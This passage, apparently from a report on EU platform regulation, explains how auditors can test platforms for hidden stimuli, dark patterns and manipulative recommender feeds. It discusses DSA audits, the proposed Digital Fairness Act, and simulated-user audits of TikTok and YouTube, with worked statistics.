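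The auditors may also have done more than the published reports show. Platforms can keep confidential details out of the public version, and Solarova and colleagues did not have the confidential annexes, which contain detailed technical procedures. For example, EY may have measured YouTube's error rate in classifying ages and put it in an annex. Non-disclosure agreements would probably keep the auditors from saying so in an interview. Outsiders therefore have to trust the audit, although its purpose was to reduce the need for trust.

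A deeper problem is that these methods come from financial auditing, where a control that works today will usually work tomorrow unless someone changes it. But recommender systems keep learning from new data, and companies constantly test new versions. Auditors may also rely on the platform's own account of its algorithm, which can be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite research on TikTok's explanations for its recommendations. For accounts that had never commented, 34% of the videos came with the explanation that the user had commented on similar ones.

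One proposal is to add behavioural audits with simulated users. For example, automated accounts would pose as users aged 14 to 17 and 18 to 25 with the same interests, and use a platform for up to an hour a day over 20 days. The auditor would then count the ads related to those interests. If the minors' accounts did not receive significantly fewer of these ads than the adults' accounts, the auditor would conclude that the platform was profiling minors.

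This rule can lead to the wrong conclusion. A small audit will often find no statistically significant difference even when one exists, so auditors could accuse a platform that treats minors correctly. A large audit could find that minors see significantly fewer personalised ads than adults, but the DSA forbids showing minors any. Comparing minors with each other would be better. Two groups of accounts with a stated age of 15 could build up different interests, one in fitness and one in gaming, and then watch the same videos. If the fitness group saw more fitness ads, the videos on screen could not explain the difference, and profiling would be the likely cause.

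Solarova and colleagues work on behavioural audits themselves, which may make them quicker to see the faults of the alternative, but they also acknowledge their own method's weaknesses. Simulated users behave less naturally than people, each platform needs its own software, and other researchers often cannot replicate the results. Behavioural audits also cannot check a company's security, staffing or internal procedures. Solarova and colleagues therefore recommend using both kinds of audit together. This seems right for the manipulation bans too, since a behavioural audit can test whether the precautions described in a provider's documents work.

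Under the DSA, a platform selects and pays its own auditor and can choose another firm next time. Solarova and colleagues warn of "audit capture", in which this dependence biases the results. To limit this risk, the DSA bars a firm from auditing a platform if it has sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the preceding 12 months. A firm also may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the result. These rules address the most obvious conflicts of interest, but a firm that hopes to be rehired for the full ten years still has a reason to avoid displeasing the platform.

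KPMG's report on TikTok shows that a paid auditor can reach unfavorable conclusions about its client. The four reports contain no direct evidence that money influenced any conclusion, but such evidence would be unlikely to appear in them, because a lenient method looks the same whether the auditor chose it out of habit, for lack of technical skill or to please the client. Possible remedies include making platforms change auditors more often, creating publicly funded audit bodies, and having adversarial auditors try to prove the platform wrong. Independent researchers already do something similar to the last when they test platforms from outside, although they have much less access than EY or KPMG.

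## Testing for hidden stimuli and manipulative interface designs

An outside auditor without access to a company's code or logs can still record everything its system shows and plays, and some manipulative techniques are detectable in such a recording. Hidden images and sounds are the classic example, though probably a rare one. Manipulative interface designs, often called dark patterns, are far more common, such as a countdown timer that restarts when it reaches zero or a cancel button placed three menus deep.

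### Capturing hidden images and sounds

A video at 60 frames per second shows each frame for 16.7 milliseconds, so someone could hide an image by inserting a single frame. To find it, the auditor needs a recording that keeps every frame. A recorder that runs at 30 frames per second skips every other one, so it has an even chance of missing a one-frame image. Compression can also blur a faint image beyond recognition. Saving the original video file is safer, as is capturing the signal from the video cable with a device that records it without loss. If an app draws its images on the phone itself, the auditor can film the screen with a high-speed camera.

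Software then compares each frame with its neighbours. An inserted frame differs from the frames on either side of it, which resemble each other. At an ordinary cut, the first frame of the new shot differs from the one before it but resembles the one after. A program can search an hour of video (216,000 frames) for the inserted-frame pattern. A person can then review the matches, since camera flashes and playback errors produce the same pattern.

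This comparison will miss a faint image that stays on the screen for several seconds, because no single frame stands out. To find such an image, the auditor needs to subtract a clean copy of the video from the suspect one. If no clean copy is available, the auditor can download the same video through several simulated users and check whether the system adds anything for some of them.

To look for speech hidden under music, an auditor can run speech recognition on the soundtrack before and after removing the music with software, then listen wherever the second transcript contains extra words. Subtracting one stereo channel from the other can expose a voice present in only one of them. Speech recognition sometimes finds words in noise, so the auditor should also run it on soundtracks known to contain no hidden speech to learn how often this happens.

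### Testing whether people can detect the stimulus

An image can be brief without being subliminal. In *Detecting meaning in RSVP at 13 ms per picture*, Mary Potter and colleagues (2014) showed people rapid sequences of pictures, with each picture displayed for as little as 13 milliseconds. The viewers could still tell, better than chance, whether a sequence had contained a picture that matched a description. Visibility also depends on contrast and on what appears next. An image is much harder to see when it is immediately followed by a busy pattern than by a blank screen.

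The auditor has to test a suspected hidden stimulus on people. Asking them whether they saw anything is unreliable, because cautious people say no when they saw something but aren't sure. In a forced-choice test, each participant watches two versions of a clip in random order, one with the stimulus and one without, and says which one contained it. Someone who can't see the stimulus will be right about half the time by chance.

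Suppose 40 people each judge 50 pairs, and 1,034 of the 2,000 answers (51.7%) are right. If everyone were guessing, the standard error of this percentage would be √(0.5 × 0.5 / 2,000), or about 1.1 percentage points. The result is 1.5 standard errors above chance, and guessing would produce a result at least that high about 6% of the time. By the usual 5% threshold, the auditor has not shown that people can detect the stimulus.

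A score close to chance is not yet evidence that people can't see the stimulus. The 95% confidence interval for the score runs from 49.5% to 53.9%. If people see the stimulus in a share *d* of the trials and guess in the rest, their expected score is *d* + (1 − *d*)/2, so the upper limit of 53.9% corresponds to a *d* of about 8%. An auditor who had decided beforehand to call a stimulus undetectable if people saw it in fewer than 10% of trials could therefore call this one undetectable. With only 200 answers, the interval would be about three times as wide, and the same score would not support that conclusion.

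Small tests have misled researchers about whether people were aware of what they had learned. *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning* (Vadillo et al., 2016) reviewed experiments in which people had supposedly learned visual patterns without being aware of them. Most of the individual awareness tests found nothing significant, but participants did better than chance when the results were pooled.

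The average can also hide a few participants who can see the stimulus. A participant who only guesses has about a 3% chance of getting 32 or more of 50 right, so among 40 guessers one or two would probably do so. If eight participants scored that high, some of them were able to see the stimulus. These calculations treat the 2,000 answers as independent. If participants differ in ability, the auditor should calculate the interval from the 40 individual scores instead. Including some pairs with an easily visible stimulus helps check that participants are paying attention.

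Because test participants are looking for the stimulus, they may detect a frame that ordinary users of an app would miss. That frame could still count as "subliminal" on the European Commission's broad reading of the term.

### Whether hidden stimuli change behaviour

The popular belief in subliminal advertising comes largely from James Vicary, an American market researcher. In 1957 he said that he had flashed "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" during films at a New Jersey cinema, and that popcorn sales had risen by more than half and Coca-Cola sales by 18%. He never published his data, and in 1962 he admitted to the trade magazine *Advertising Age* that he had collected too little to mean anything.

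Later experiments were more careful and found much weaker effects. In 1996, Charles Trappey combined 23 studies in *A meta-analysis of consumer choice and subliminal advertising* and found a correlation of about 0.06 between subliminal advertising and what people chose, which accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in choices.

In *Double-blind tests of subliminal self-help audiotapes*, Anthony Greenwald and colleagues (1991) gave people commercial tapes with hidden spoken messages that were supposed to improve either memory or self-esteem. Some of the tapes were mislabeled. After a month, neither kind of tape had produced its advertised effect, but more than a third of the participants believed they had improved in whatever the label promised. Users' own reports of how a system has influenced them may therefore mislead auditors.

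Some evidence suggests that hidden stimuli can influence people who already want something. In *Beyond Vicary's fantasies* (2006), Johan Karremans and colleagues flashed the name of an iced tea for 23 milliseconds at a time while participants did a visual task. Those shown the name chose the tea over another drink more often, but only if they were thirsty. In a 2011 follow-up, the same group found the effect only in thirsty people who did not habitually drink the brand. The participants chose a drink within minutes, in a laboratory, at no cost to themselves.

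These studies are part of a larger literature on priming, in which exposure to a word or idea influences later behaviour. *From primed concepts to action* (Weingarten et al., 2016) combined 352 results from experiments with words, some hidden and some visible. The average effect was about a third of a standard deviation, which would put the average primed person ahead of roughly 63% of the unprimed group. The effect was stronger when people valued the goal the words suggested, which fits the findings on thirst.

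Some well-known priming effects have disappeared in larger studies. In 1998, two Dutch psychologists reported that people who had thought about professors did 13% better on a trivia test than people who had thought about football hooligans. Twenty-three laboratories repeated the experiment with 4,493 participants, and Michael O'Donnell and colleagues (2018) reported a difference of 0.14%. That prime was fully visible, so the failed replication provides little direct evidence about hidden primes. But it suggests that an average effect size drawn from the older literature is probably too high.

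### What a hidden stimulus would prove under the ban

If an auditor found the words "bet again" in single frames of a gambling app's videos, and a forced-choice test confirmed that people could not see them, the auditor would have nearly established the condition on technique in Article 5(1)(a). The auditor would still have to show that an AI system deployed the frames, for example by generating them or choosing who received them. If a video editor pasted them in by hand and every user saw the same video, the manipulation bans might not apply.

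The frames would also be good evidence of an objective, since people rarely hide messages by accident. But the objective has to be a material distortion, and the company could cite Trappey's correlation to argue that its frames could not cause one. The auditor's best reply would probably be the research on thirst. People who open a gambling app already want to bet, so they are the most likely to respond, and they can lose far more than the price of an iced tea. This reasoning supports running an experiment with the app's actual users but cannot replace one. The same frames in a soft-drink advertisement would be very unlikely to lead to significant harm.

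If the search finds nothing, the auditor can rule out hidden stimuli only in the material captured. A system that adds them only for certain users or only late at night could still pass.

### Finding dark patterns automatically

Few companies need to hide a stimulus in a single frame, because they can mislead users with a visible button. Psychology can help auditors decide what to look for. Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann (2024), in *Regulating AI*, drew on cognitive psychology and behavioural economics to identify three subliminal and five manipulative techniques that AI might use, and illustrated how each might work in practice.

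Automated searches at scale began with *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Arunesh Mathur and colleagues, 2019). The researchers used a crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, to search about 11,000 English-language shopping sites. It added products to the basket and went to the checkout, saving the text on the way. Software grouped similar pieces of text, and the researchers read the groups to decide which were dark patterns. They found 1,818 cases on about 11% of the sites. By revisiting pages and reading their code, they also showed that some claims were false. Some timers restarted after running out, and some messages about how many people were viewing a product used random numbers.

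Language models can now do much of the reading involved in checking interfaces for deceptive patterns. Asmit Nayak and colleagues built AutoBot, which detects these patterns from screenshots (*Automatically Detecting Online Deceptive Patterns*, 2025). A vision model locates the buttons, boxes and text, and a language model then classifies whether they form a deceptive pattern in context. AutoBot achieved an F1 score of 0.93 out of a maximum of 1. The F1 score combines the share of deceptive patterns that a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct.

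Such a score can greatly overstate how well a detector will perform in an audit, because it depends on how common dark patterns are in the test material. If a detector finds 93% of real cases and wrongly flags 2% of clean screens, then in 10,000 screens with 100 real cases it would flag 93 real cases and 198 clean screens. About two-thirds of its flags would be false. A person can review 291 flagged screens in a day or so. The seven missed cases are a bigger problem, because they are among more than 9,700 unflagged screens and a random check of 500 would probably find none of them.

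The definition and the search method also strongly affect the result. In early 2023, the European Commission and national consumer authorities reported that they had checked 399 online shops for three kinds of design: fake countdown timers, interfaces that steer people towards certain choices, and hidden information. They found at least one in 148 shops, or 37%. Kitson (2026), in *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off*, reports that Michael McGrath, the EU's consumer protection commissioner, has cited a figure of 97% for popular platforms. That figure comes from a 2022 study in which people examined 75 popular websites and apps by hand. The increase from the 11% found by Mathur's crawler to 97% is therefore no evidence that dark patterns became nine times as common. The crawler read only text on shopping sites, while the human testers could notice almost anything on the most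 popular services.

### What a crawler misses

A crawler's single screenshot of each page cannot show whether a "last chance" offer returns every morning, or whether an app asks for access to contacts again after the user has refused twice. To detect these patterns, auditors need to visit repeatedly and record the times, which multiplies the work.

Personalised prompts are harder to capture. If a system offers a discount only to people it predicts will cancel, a new account with no history will never see the offer. Many of the worst designs also appear only after login, and only subscribers see the cancellation screens. To reach these, the auditor needs simulated users with a history and perhaps a paid subscription, or data donation from real users who record their screens. Companies also show different versions of a page to different users, so a single visit captures only one version.

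AI agents that operate a browser can get much further into a website than the 2019 crawler could, because they can register, fill in forms and attempt to cancel. But the designs they are supposed to report can also mislead them. *SusBench* (Guo et al., 2025) inserted dark patterns into real websites and compared how people and AI agents responded. Both were particularly susceptible to preselected options, trick wording and hidden information. An agent that overlooks a pre-ticked box for insurance, for example, will buy the insurance without reporting a problem. The auditor should therefore save the screens for another model or a person to examine, and compare what the agent set out to buy with what it bought.

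Auditors also need separate tests for a chatbot's replies, which can include pleas for the user to stay even when the interface displays no buttons.

### TikTok and the infinite scroll

Some designs, such as TikTok's endless feed, are easy to find without a crawler but hard to judge. On 6 February 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok's addictive design breached the DSA. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the Commission's finding that constantly rewarding users with new videos could push them into "autopilot mode". The Commission also criticised autoplay and the highly personalised recommender system.

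According to the Commission, TikTok failed to properly assess how these features could harm users' well-being and disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how often people opened the app and how long minors spent on it at night. The Commission also considered TikTok's existing measures, including screen-time limits, insufficient and suggested that TikTok change the app's basic design.

TikTok called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" and said it would challenge them by every available means. The company has the right to reply before the Commission decides. Stokel-Walker cites a reported 2025 sales target of up to 186 billion dollars for TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, which would put the DSA's maximum fine of 6% of annual sales at about 11 billion dollars.

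Further preliminary findings followed in July, on the protection of minors, and in November, on "rabbit holes" of harmful videos (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, 2026) counts five sets of preliminary findings against TikTok and notes that far-reaching consequences have yet to follow. No final decision on the addictive design appears to be public as of early December 2026.

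Because this is a DSA case, the Commission does not have to prove that the scroll materially distorted anyone's decisions. Its evidence would still be useful under the manipulation bans, since TikTok holds data on night-time use and how often users open the app. But those figures alone would not show that the scroll caused any lost sleep.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would deal with many of these designs directly. The Act would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, whose standards the Commission borrowed for its guidelines on the manipulation bans. It would apply to any trader that targets consumers in the EU, whether or not the trader uses AI.

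Article 10 of the proposal would prohibit online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise to materially distort their economic behaviour. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would also add a list of deceptive designs that are unfair in all circumstances, which the Commission could extend without a new law. The list has ten entries. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions false claims of low stock, pre-ticked add-ons and nagging pop-ups. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) adds fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and deliberately complicated ways of refusing.

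Addictive features get milder treatment under Article 17, which covers features such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks (counts of consecutive days of app use) and certain interactions with AI. Companies could keep these features but would have to let users switch them off. The Commission considered requiring companies to disable them by default but decided against it, partly out of concern for business models and the consumer experience. *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, argued that many adults like these features, for example streaks in sport or language apps. The KIDS Act, proposed in September, would ban them for children.

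Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, expects Article 17 to produce a new "stupid cookie banner", with users clicking through a list of features whenever they open an app. The think tank ITIF (2026) objects that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction, and that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could cover books and television. ITIF is right that heavy use alone does not prove addiction, but the duty to provide a switch does not depend on a diagnosis, and people may have good reason to want autoplay off even if they are not addicted.

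An auditor could check much of Article 17 by using a simulated user to find the autoplay switch, count the steps to reach it, turn autoplay off and see whether the next video starts anyway. The auditor could also check a month later whether an update had turned autoplay back on. Testing what the switch does matters because an audit can otherwise stop at confirming that a setting exists, as the DSA audits of Facebook and Instagram did.

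All of this is still a proposal, which Parliament and the Council of member states have to negotiate. It would apply 12 months after entering into force. *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026) discusses the draft alongside a timetable under which it would bind companies in full by 2030 at the latest. Where the draft overlaps with the DSA, the DSA would take precedence.

### Banning designs or banning effects

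Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, point out that the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Supporters of outright bans expect them to be much easier to enforce than rules about effects. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the digital rights group EDRi, argues that consumer law already forbids many dark patterns, but that they spread anyway because authorities had to show unfairness through complex legal assessments.

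How much easier the auditor's work becomes depends on the design:

| Banned design | What an auditor would record | What could remain in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-ticked add-on | The order page before anyone touches it | Very little |
| Repeated attempts to reverse a decision | How often the request returns after a refusal, over several sessions | How many repeats are too many |
| Complicated refusal | The clicks and seconds needed to accept and to refuse | Whether the company made it complicated deliberately |
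| False claim of low stock | The claim on different days and from different accounts | How much stock the shop really had |
| Fake notification | The text and time of each notification | Whether the event it announced took place |

A screenshot is nearly enough to prove a breach involving a pre-ticked box. For false low-stock claims and fake notifications, the auditor may need the company's own records, so proving a breach could require as much access as some tests of effects. But the auditor doesn't have to prove, for any of the five practices, that a person made a worse decision or suffered significant harm, which is the most expensive part of a case under the manipulation bans.

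The usual objection to a list of banned designs is that companies can easily work around it. If the law bans pre-ticked boxes, a shop can replace the box with a large green "Yes" and a small grey "No". It can test the new screen in a few days, while the Commission would need far longer to add that design to the list. AI makes this worse because a system that writes a different prompt for every user has no fixed design to list.

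Article 29 of the proposal would ban conduct that undermines compliance with the new rules on digital fairness, and the general prohibition in Article 10 would cover manipulative designs that are not on the list. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the Commission's power to update the list but criticise its restriction to the section on digital practices. In May, the DSA Observatory's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) had called for both a longer list and a broad ban on unfair design, to address root causes as well as symptoms.

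Combining a list of banned designs with a general ban seems sensible, but difficult cases remain. If a company replaces a listed design with an unlisted one, the auditor has to show that the new screen is likely to deceive, manipulate or materially distort behaviour, and a screenshot will seldom be enough. Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, calls the general ban ambitious and says that it will depend on effective enforcement. A company might also defend a feature by saying that users can turn it off. Domínguez de Olazábal wants the text to clarify that such a feature can still be unlawful.

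## Testing recommender systems with simulated users

A screenshot can show that a video feed never ends, but not that the feed fills up with sad videos for someone who lingers on them. To test this, an auditor has to use the platform as such a person would for several days and compare the recommendations with another user's. Simulated users make this possible without showing the videos to a real teenager.

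### How the test works

Suppose an auditor wants to know how TikTok's For You feed, the app's main stream of recommended videos, responds to an interest in sad videos. The test could run as follows:

1. Create 80 new accounts with the same stated age and country, each with its own device profile and internet address.
2. Choose 40 of them at random for treatment. A script watches every sad video for 30 seconds and skips all other videos after five.
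3. Pair each of the other 40, the controls, with a treated account. At the same time of day, the control watches equally many videos for 30 seconds, but the script picks them at random.
4. Save every recommendation in order, including the skipped ones.
5. Label each video as sad or not, without knowing which account received it.
6. Compare the share of sad videos in the two groups.

The auditor needs controls because TikTok shows some sad videos to everyone, and a disaster in the news could lead it to show more of them to all 80 accounts at once.

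Accounts that behave identically can still receive very different feeds. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) ran two identical accounts side by side and found that the hashtags in their feeds had an average similarity of only 10%. A difference between one treated account and one control is therefore very weak evidence that the treatment had an effect. Earlier tests can also affect later ones. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, used each account only once and ran its software on computers inside the country.

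The platform may not register everything the script does. Mosnar and colleagues requested their accounts' data from TikTok under EU data protection law. The viewing history matched the script almost exactly, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. Likes and follows were also missing for ordinary accounts that used TikTok's website instead of its app. An auditor who tested likes through the website could wrongly conclude that they have no effect.

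Platforms also look for automated accounts. TikTok banned five of these accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, it banned them so quickly that the researchers had to give up.

Auditors who study the feed will exaggerate the effect of the treatment if they drop the accounts whose feeds did not change. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) trained 20 accounts to look left-wing or right-wing and kept the 17 whose feeds matched the intended leaning. This was reasonable because the study was about the comments under videos, not the feeds.

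### Measuring exposure

For each account, the auditor calculates the share of recommended videos that contain the target content, in this case sadness. The exposure measure is the average share for treated accounts minus the average share for controls.

If the treated accounts average 28% and the controls 6%, the difference is 22 percentage points. If the shares have a standard deviation of 15 points within each group, the standard error of the difference is √(15²/40 + 15²/40), or about 3.35 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 6.6 points, on either side of the difference, so the effect is probably between 15.4 and 28.6 points.

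This calculation uses the number of accounts (80), not the thousands of videos they received, because the videos in one feed depend on each other. Once TikTok's algorithm has inferred that an account likes sad videos, the next hundred recommendations all reflect that one inference. If each account received 300 videos and the auditor treated all 24,000 as independent, the margin would shrink to about 0.9 points, which is much too narrow.

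Labelling errors also affect the result. Suppose the labelling software labels 80% of sad videos and 5% of other videos as sad. If the true share of sad videos is *t*, the software will report 5% + 0.75*t*. A reported 28% then corresponds to a true share of about 31%, and a reported 6% to about 1%, so the true difference is about 29 points instead of 22. Errors make an effect look smaller if the error rates are the same in both groups. They can make it look larger if the rates differ, for example because the treated accounts receive many love songs that the software mislabels as sad.

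### Separating the algorithm from the user

The 22-point difference shows that the feed responds to what a user watches. Almost any recommender system does this, and people who watch cooking videos are usually glad to get more of them. It is harder to tell whether the system takes people further than they would have gone on their own. Researchers have argued about this for years, mostly over whether YouTube radicalises its users. *Systematic review* (Yesilada and Lewandowsky, 2022) examined 23 studies of YouTube and problematic content. Fourteen implicated the recommender system, seven had mixed results and two did not implicate it.

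The largest audit came a year later, in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained 100,000 simulated users by having each watch 100 videos from one of five political positions, from very left to very right. They then recorded each user's homepage and followed the "up next" recommendations for up to 20 videos. The first video on the homepage was very left-wing for 58% of the very left-wing users and very right-wing for 65.5% of the very right-wing users. The videos became only slightly more extreme as the users followed the recommendations. On a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), the average moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for the very left-wing users and from +0.77 to +0.79 for the very right-wing users.

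At most 2.5% of the recommendations came from channels that earlier researchers had listed as problematic, such as conspiracy channels, but over 32% of the simulated users encountered at least one. A company will naturally quote the lower figure and its critics the higher one, but the two are consistent. If each of 20 recommendations has a 2.5% chance of being problematic, about 40% of users will get at least one.

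Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues objected in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) that audits like this lack the right comparison. They took the viewing histories of 125 real people from a panel of 87,988 Americans, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each person, four simulated users watched the same 60 videos. One then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched, while the other three chose from YouTube's recommendations by simple rules, such as always taking the top suggestion. On average, the accounts that followed the recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real person had. The gap was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers.

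The two results are compatible because each study compares the recommendations with something different. YouTube may recommend more right-wing videos to a right-wing viewer than to a centrist, as Haroon and colleagues found, and still recommend fewer than that viewer would pick. Haroon's simulated users also watched only videos from one political position, while Hosseinmardi's repeated the more varied viewing habits of real people.

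Article 5(1)(a) refers to a decision the person would not otherwise have taken, which favours the comparison that Hosseinmardi and colleagues made. But the real people in their study had chosen some of their videos from YouTube's recommendations, so the algorithm had already influenced the "preferences" that the researchers used as a baseline. The study also covers only desktop users, and the researchers compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

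Even a very large audit may not reveal why a feed is skewed. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 323 completed week-long runs, which collected more than 280,000 recommendations. Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5% more content favourable to their side than accounts trained on Democratic videos did. The researchers built 48 models of the feeds TikTok would produce if it followed only likes, views and similar figures, and none explained the gap. They could not tell whether it came from TikTok's rules, the supply of videos or something else. An auditor who wants to prove that a skew is an objective of the system would need internal documents or code.

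### How lingering changes a TikTok feed

Campaign groups did much of the early testing of TikTok with teenage accounts. In 2022, the Center for Countering Digital Hate opened eight accounts with a stated age of 13, then paused on videos about body image and mental health and liked them. One account received a video about suicide within three minutes. But eight accounts is a very small sample, and the group's count of mental health videos included supportive ones.

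Amnesty International's 2023 test was stronger because it had controls. The test used automated accounts posing as 13-year-olds in Kenya and the United States. After five to six hours, nearly half the videos shown to accounts interested in mental health were potentially harmful, about ten times the volume shown to accounts without that interest. Amnesty International's *European Commission must urgently enforce landmark law to stop TikTok's addictive harms* (2026) refers to further research in France in October 2025.

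A more recent experiment separated what users search for from what they watch. Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026), in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, ran 30 new US accounts for a week in January 2026. On the first day, half searched for expressions of distress, such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and half searched for help, such as "depression help". A language model then classified each recommended video as it played. Some accounts watched mental health videos for 25 seconds longer than other videos, some skipped them and watched other videos longer, and some watched every video for six to eight seconds.

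For accounts that lingered on mental health videos, about 45% of the recommended videos were about mental health, whichever search they had started with. The share was 11–13% for accounts that skipped such videos and 16–20% for those that treated all videos alike. The search mainly affected the mix of supportive and potentially harmful videos. Lingering accounts that had searched for help received more supportive than potentially harmful videos, and the opposite was true for those that had expressed distress. Both groups were recommended videos about suicide and self-harm.

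The effect of lingering on mental health videos is large enough to be convincing, even though only ten accounts behaved in each way. Jamie and colleagues also concluded that a single search has a lasting effect on recommendations, because mental health videos still made up 11% of those shown to accounts that skipped them. This is less certain, because every account had searched for the topic and TikTok might show the same share to any new user.

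Forty videos a day is far below heavy use, since a teenager can get through that many in a quarter of an hour. Few people would linger on every video about mental health, so the 45% figure applies to a very consistent user.

### Teenage accounts and disputed labels

Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, compared accounts with stated ages of 13, 16, 19 and 40 in France, Italy and Sweden. At first, the accounts only scrolled. In a later round, they scrolled, searched for harmful keywords and scrolled again. The accounts collected 36,971 videos. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged a sample of these, which cost about 50 dollars. The table shows the estimated share of harmful videos during scrolling without a search.

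| Country | Accounts aged 13 | Accounts aged 19 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 24.5% | 22.5% |
| Italy | 27.9% | 48.6% |
| Sweden | 23.7% | 38.4% |

The alarming figure for Italian 19-year-olds comes from only three accounts, the number used for each age in each country. If accounts varied as much as in the worked example above, the margin of error for a difference between two groups of three would be about 34 points, so the 21-point gap between the younger and older Italian accounts could be due to chance. The accounts also paused for only half a second to a second between scrolls, so they barely watched the content.

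The "harmful" label is also broad, covering 13 categories based on TikTok's own guidelines, from self-harm to gambling. The most common was sexually suggestive content. To check the labels, two native speakers per country judged 300 videos. The best model's agreement with them was 0.42 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Giving the same model whole videos instead of eight still images from each raised the measured harm rates by 3 to 12 percentage points. The model also refused to judge 1.1% of the videos, which probably included some of the most harmful.

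Jamie and colleagues had similar trouble. Their software's F1 score for potentially harmful videos was about 0.65, and the largest categories of video it labelled harmful were "toxic positivity" and self-diagnosis. A company could reasonably argue that a cheerful video telling depressed people to think positively isn't harmful. An auditor can make such disputes less important by publishing the definitions in advance and reporting each category separately.

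Searches had a brief effect in Saffari and Pierri's test. Between 35% and 56% of the search results were harmful, but the level of harmful content in the feed then returned to what it had been before. Watching had a much larger effect in the American experiment. Together, these results suggest that what people spend time watching affects their feed more than what they search for, though the two audits used different topics.

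A stated age under 18 does not seem to protect users much. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) compared youth and adult accounts and, according to Jamie and colleagues, found nearly identical rates of harmful content. Saffari and Pierri describe an audit of TikTok, YouTube and Instagram by Eltaher and colleagues (2025), which found more harmful content on 13-year-olds' accounts than on 18-year-olds'.

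If child and adult profiles are shown equal amounts of harmful content, this suggests that safeguards for children are weak, but also that the system does not exploit their age, which is the concern of Article 5(1)(b). A better test is whether the feed responds to a weakness that is typical of the age. The dataset behind *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms* (2025) is a step towards such a test. Its 396 profiles on YouTube, Instagram and TikTok include ordinary 16-year-olds and 16-year-olds struggling with their mental health. If the second group received far more videos about dieting, for example, the auditor would have some evidence of exploitation. An auditor can state an age in a profile, but has to simulate disability or poverty through the profile's behaviour, and can't be sure that the system detects it.

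### When TikTok explains its recommendations

Auditors know exactly what their simulated users have done, so they can check a platform's explanations of its recommendations. Solarova and colleagues cite a study that used this method and found that TikTok attributed recommendations to comments the accounts had never made. According to Mosnar and colleagues, some accounts in that study liked videos, shared them or followed creators, while others did nothing. Many explanations referred to actions the accounts had not taken, and others were generic, such as that a video was popular in the user's country.

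False explanations matter for the condition on informed decisions in Article 5(1)(a). Someone who wants fewer sad videos and wrongly believes that their comments caused the recommendations will stop commenting but keep lingering on the videos. The auditor would still have to ask real users whether they read and believe these explanations.

### Old results and changing feeds

The same researchers reran TikTok audits whose fieldwork was more than three years old. This took them about nine person-months, partly because code was missing or no longer worked after TikTok changed its website. The earlier audits had found that following a creator influenced the feed most. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024), which used data from real users as well as automated accounts, had also found that following and liking had the most influence. But in early 2025, Mosnar and colleagues found that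 watching had the strongest effect.

TikTok may have changed its algorithm, but the missing likes and follows could also explain the result. The evidence for the new ranking is also thin, because each scenario had only one or two pairs of accounts and hashtag similarity differed by only a few points. Another measure, the popularity of the recommended videos, gave a different result. Popularity usually falls as a feed becomes more personal, but it fell by only 2% for accounts that lingered on random videos, compared with 38% for their controls. Auditors should choose their measure before seeing the data, because choosing afterwards would let them support almost any conclusion.

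An audit from 2023 is therefore weak evidence about a feed in December 2026. For a legal case, the auditor should repeat the test shortly before reporting and save enough material to show what the system did on each date.

### The Commission's findings on rabbit holes

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok's For You feed breaches the DSA. Its announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, describes a "rabbit hole effect" in which the more users interact with a type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the videos concern mental health struggles or body image. According to the Commission, endless repetition of videos about sadness, isolation or body image can harm users' mental health, especially that of minors and vulnerable adults. It believes that TikTok neither assessed this risk properly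 nor took effective measures against it, as Articles 34 and 35 require.

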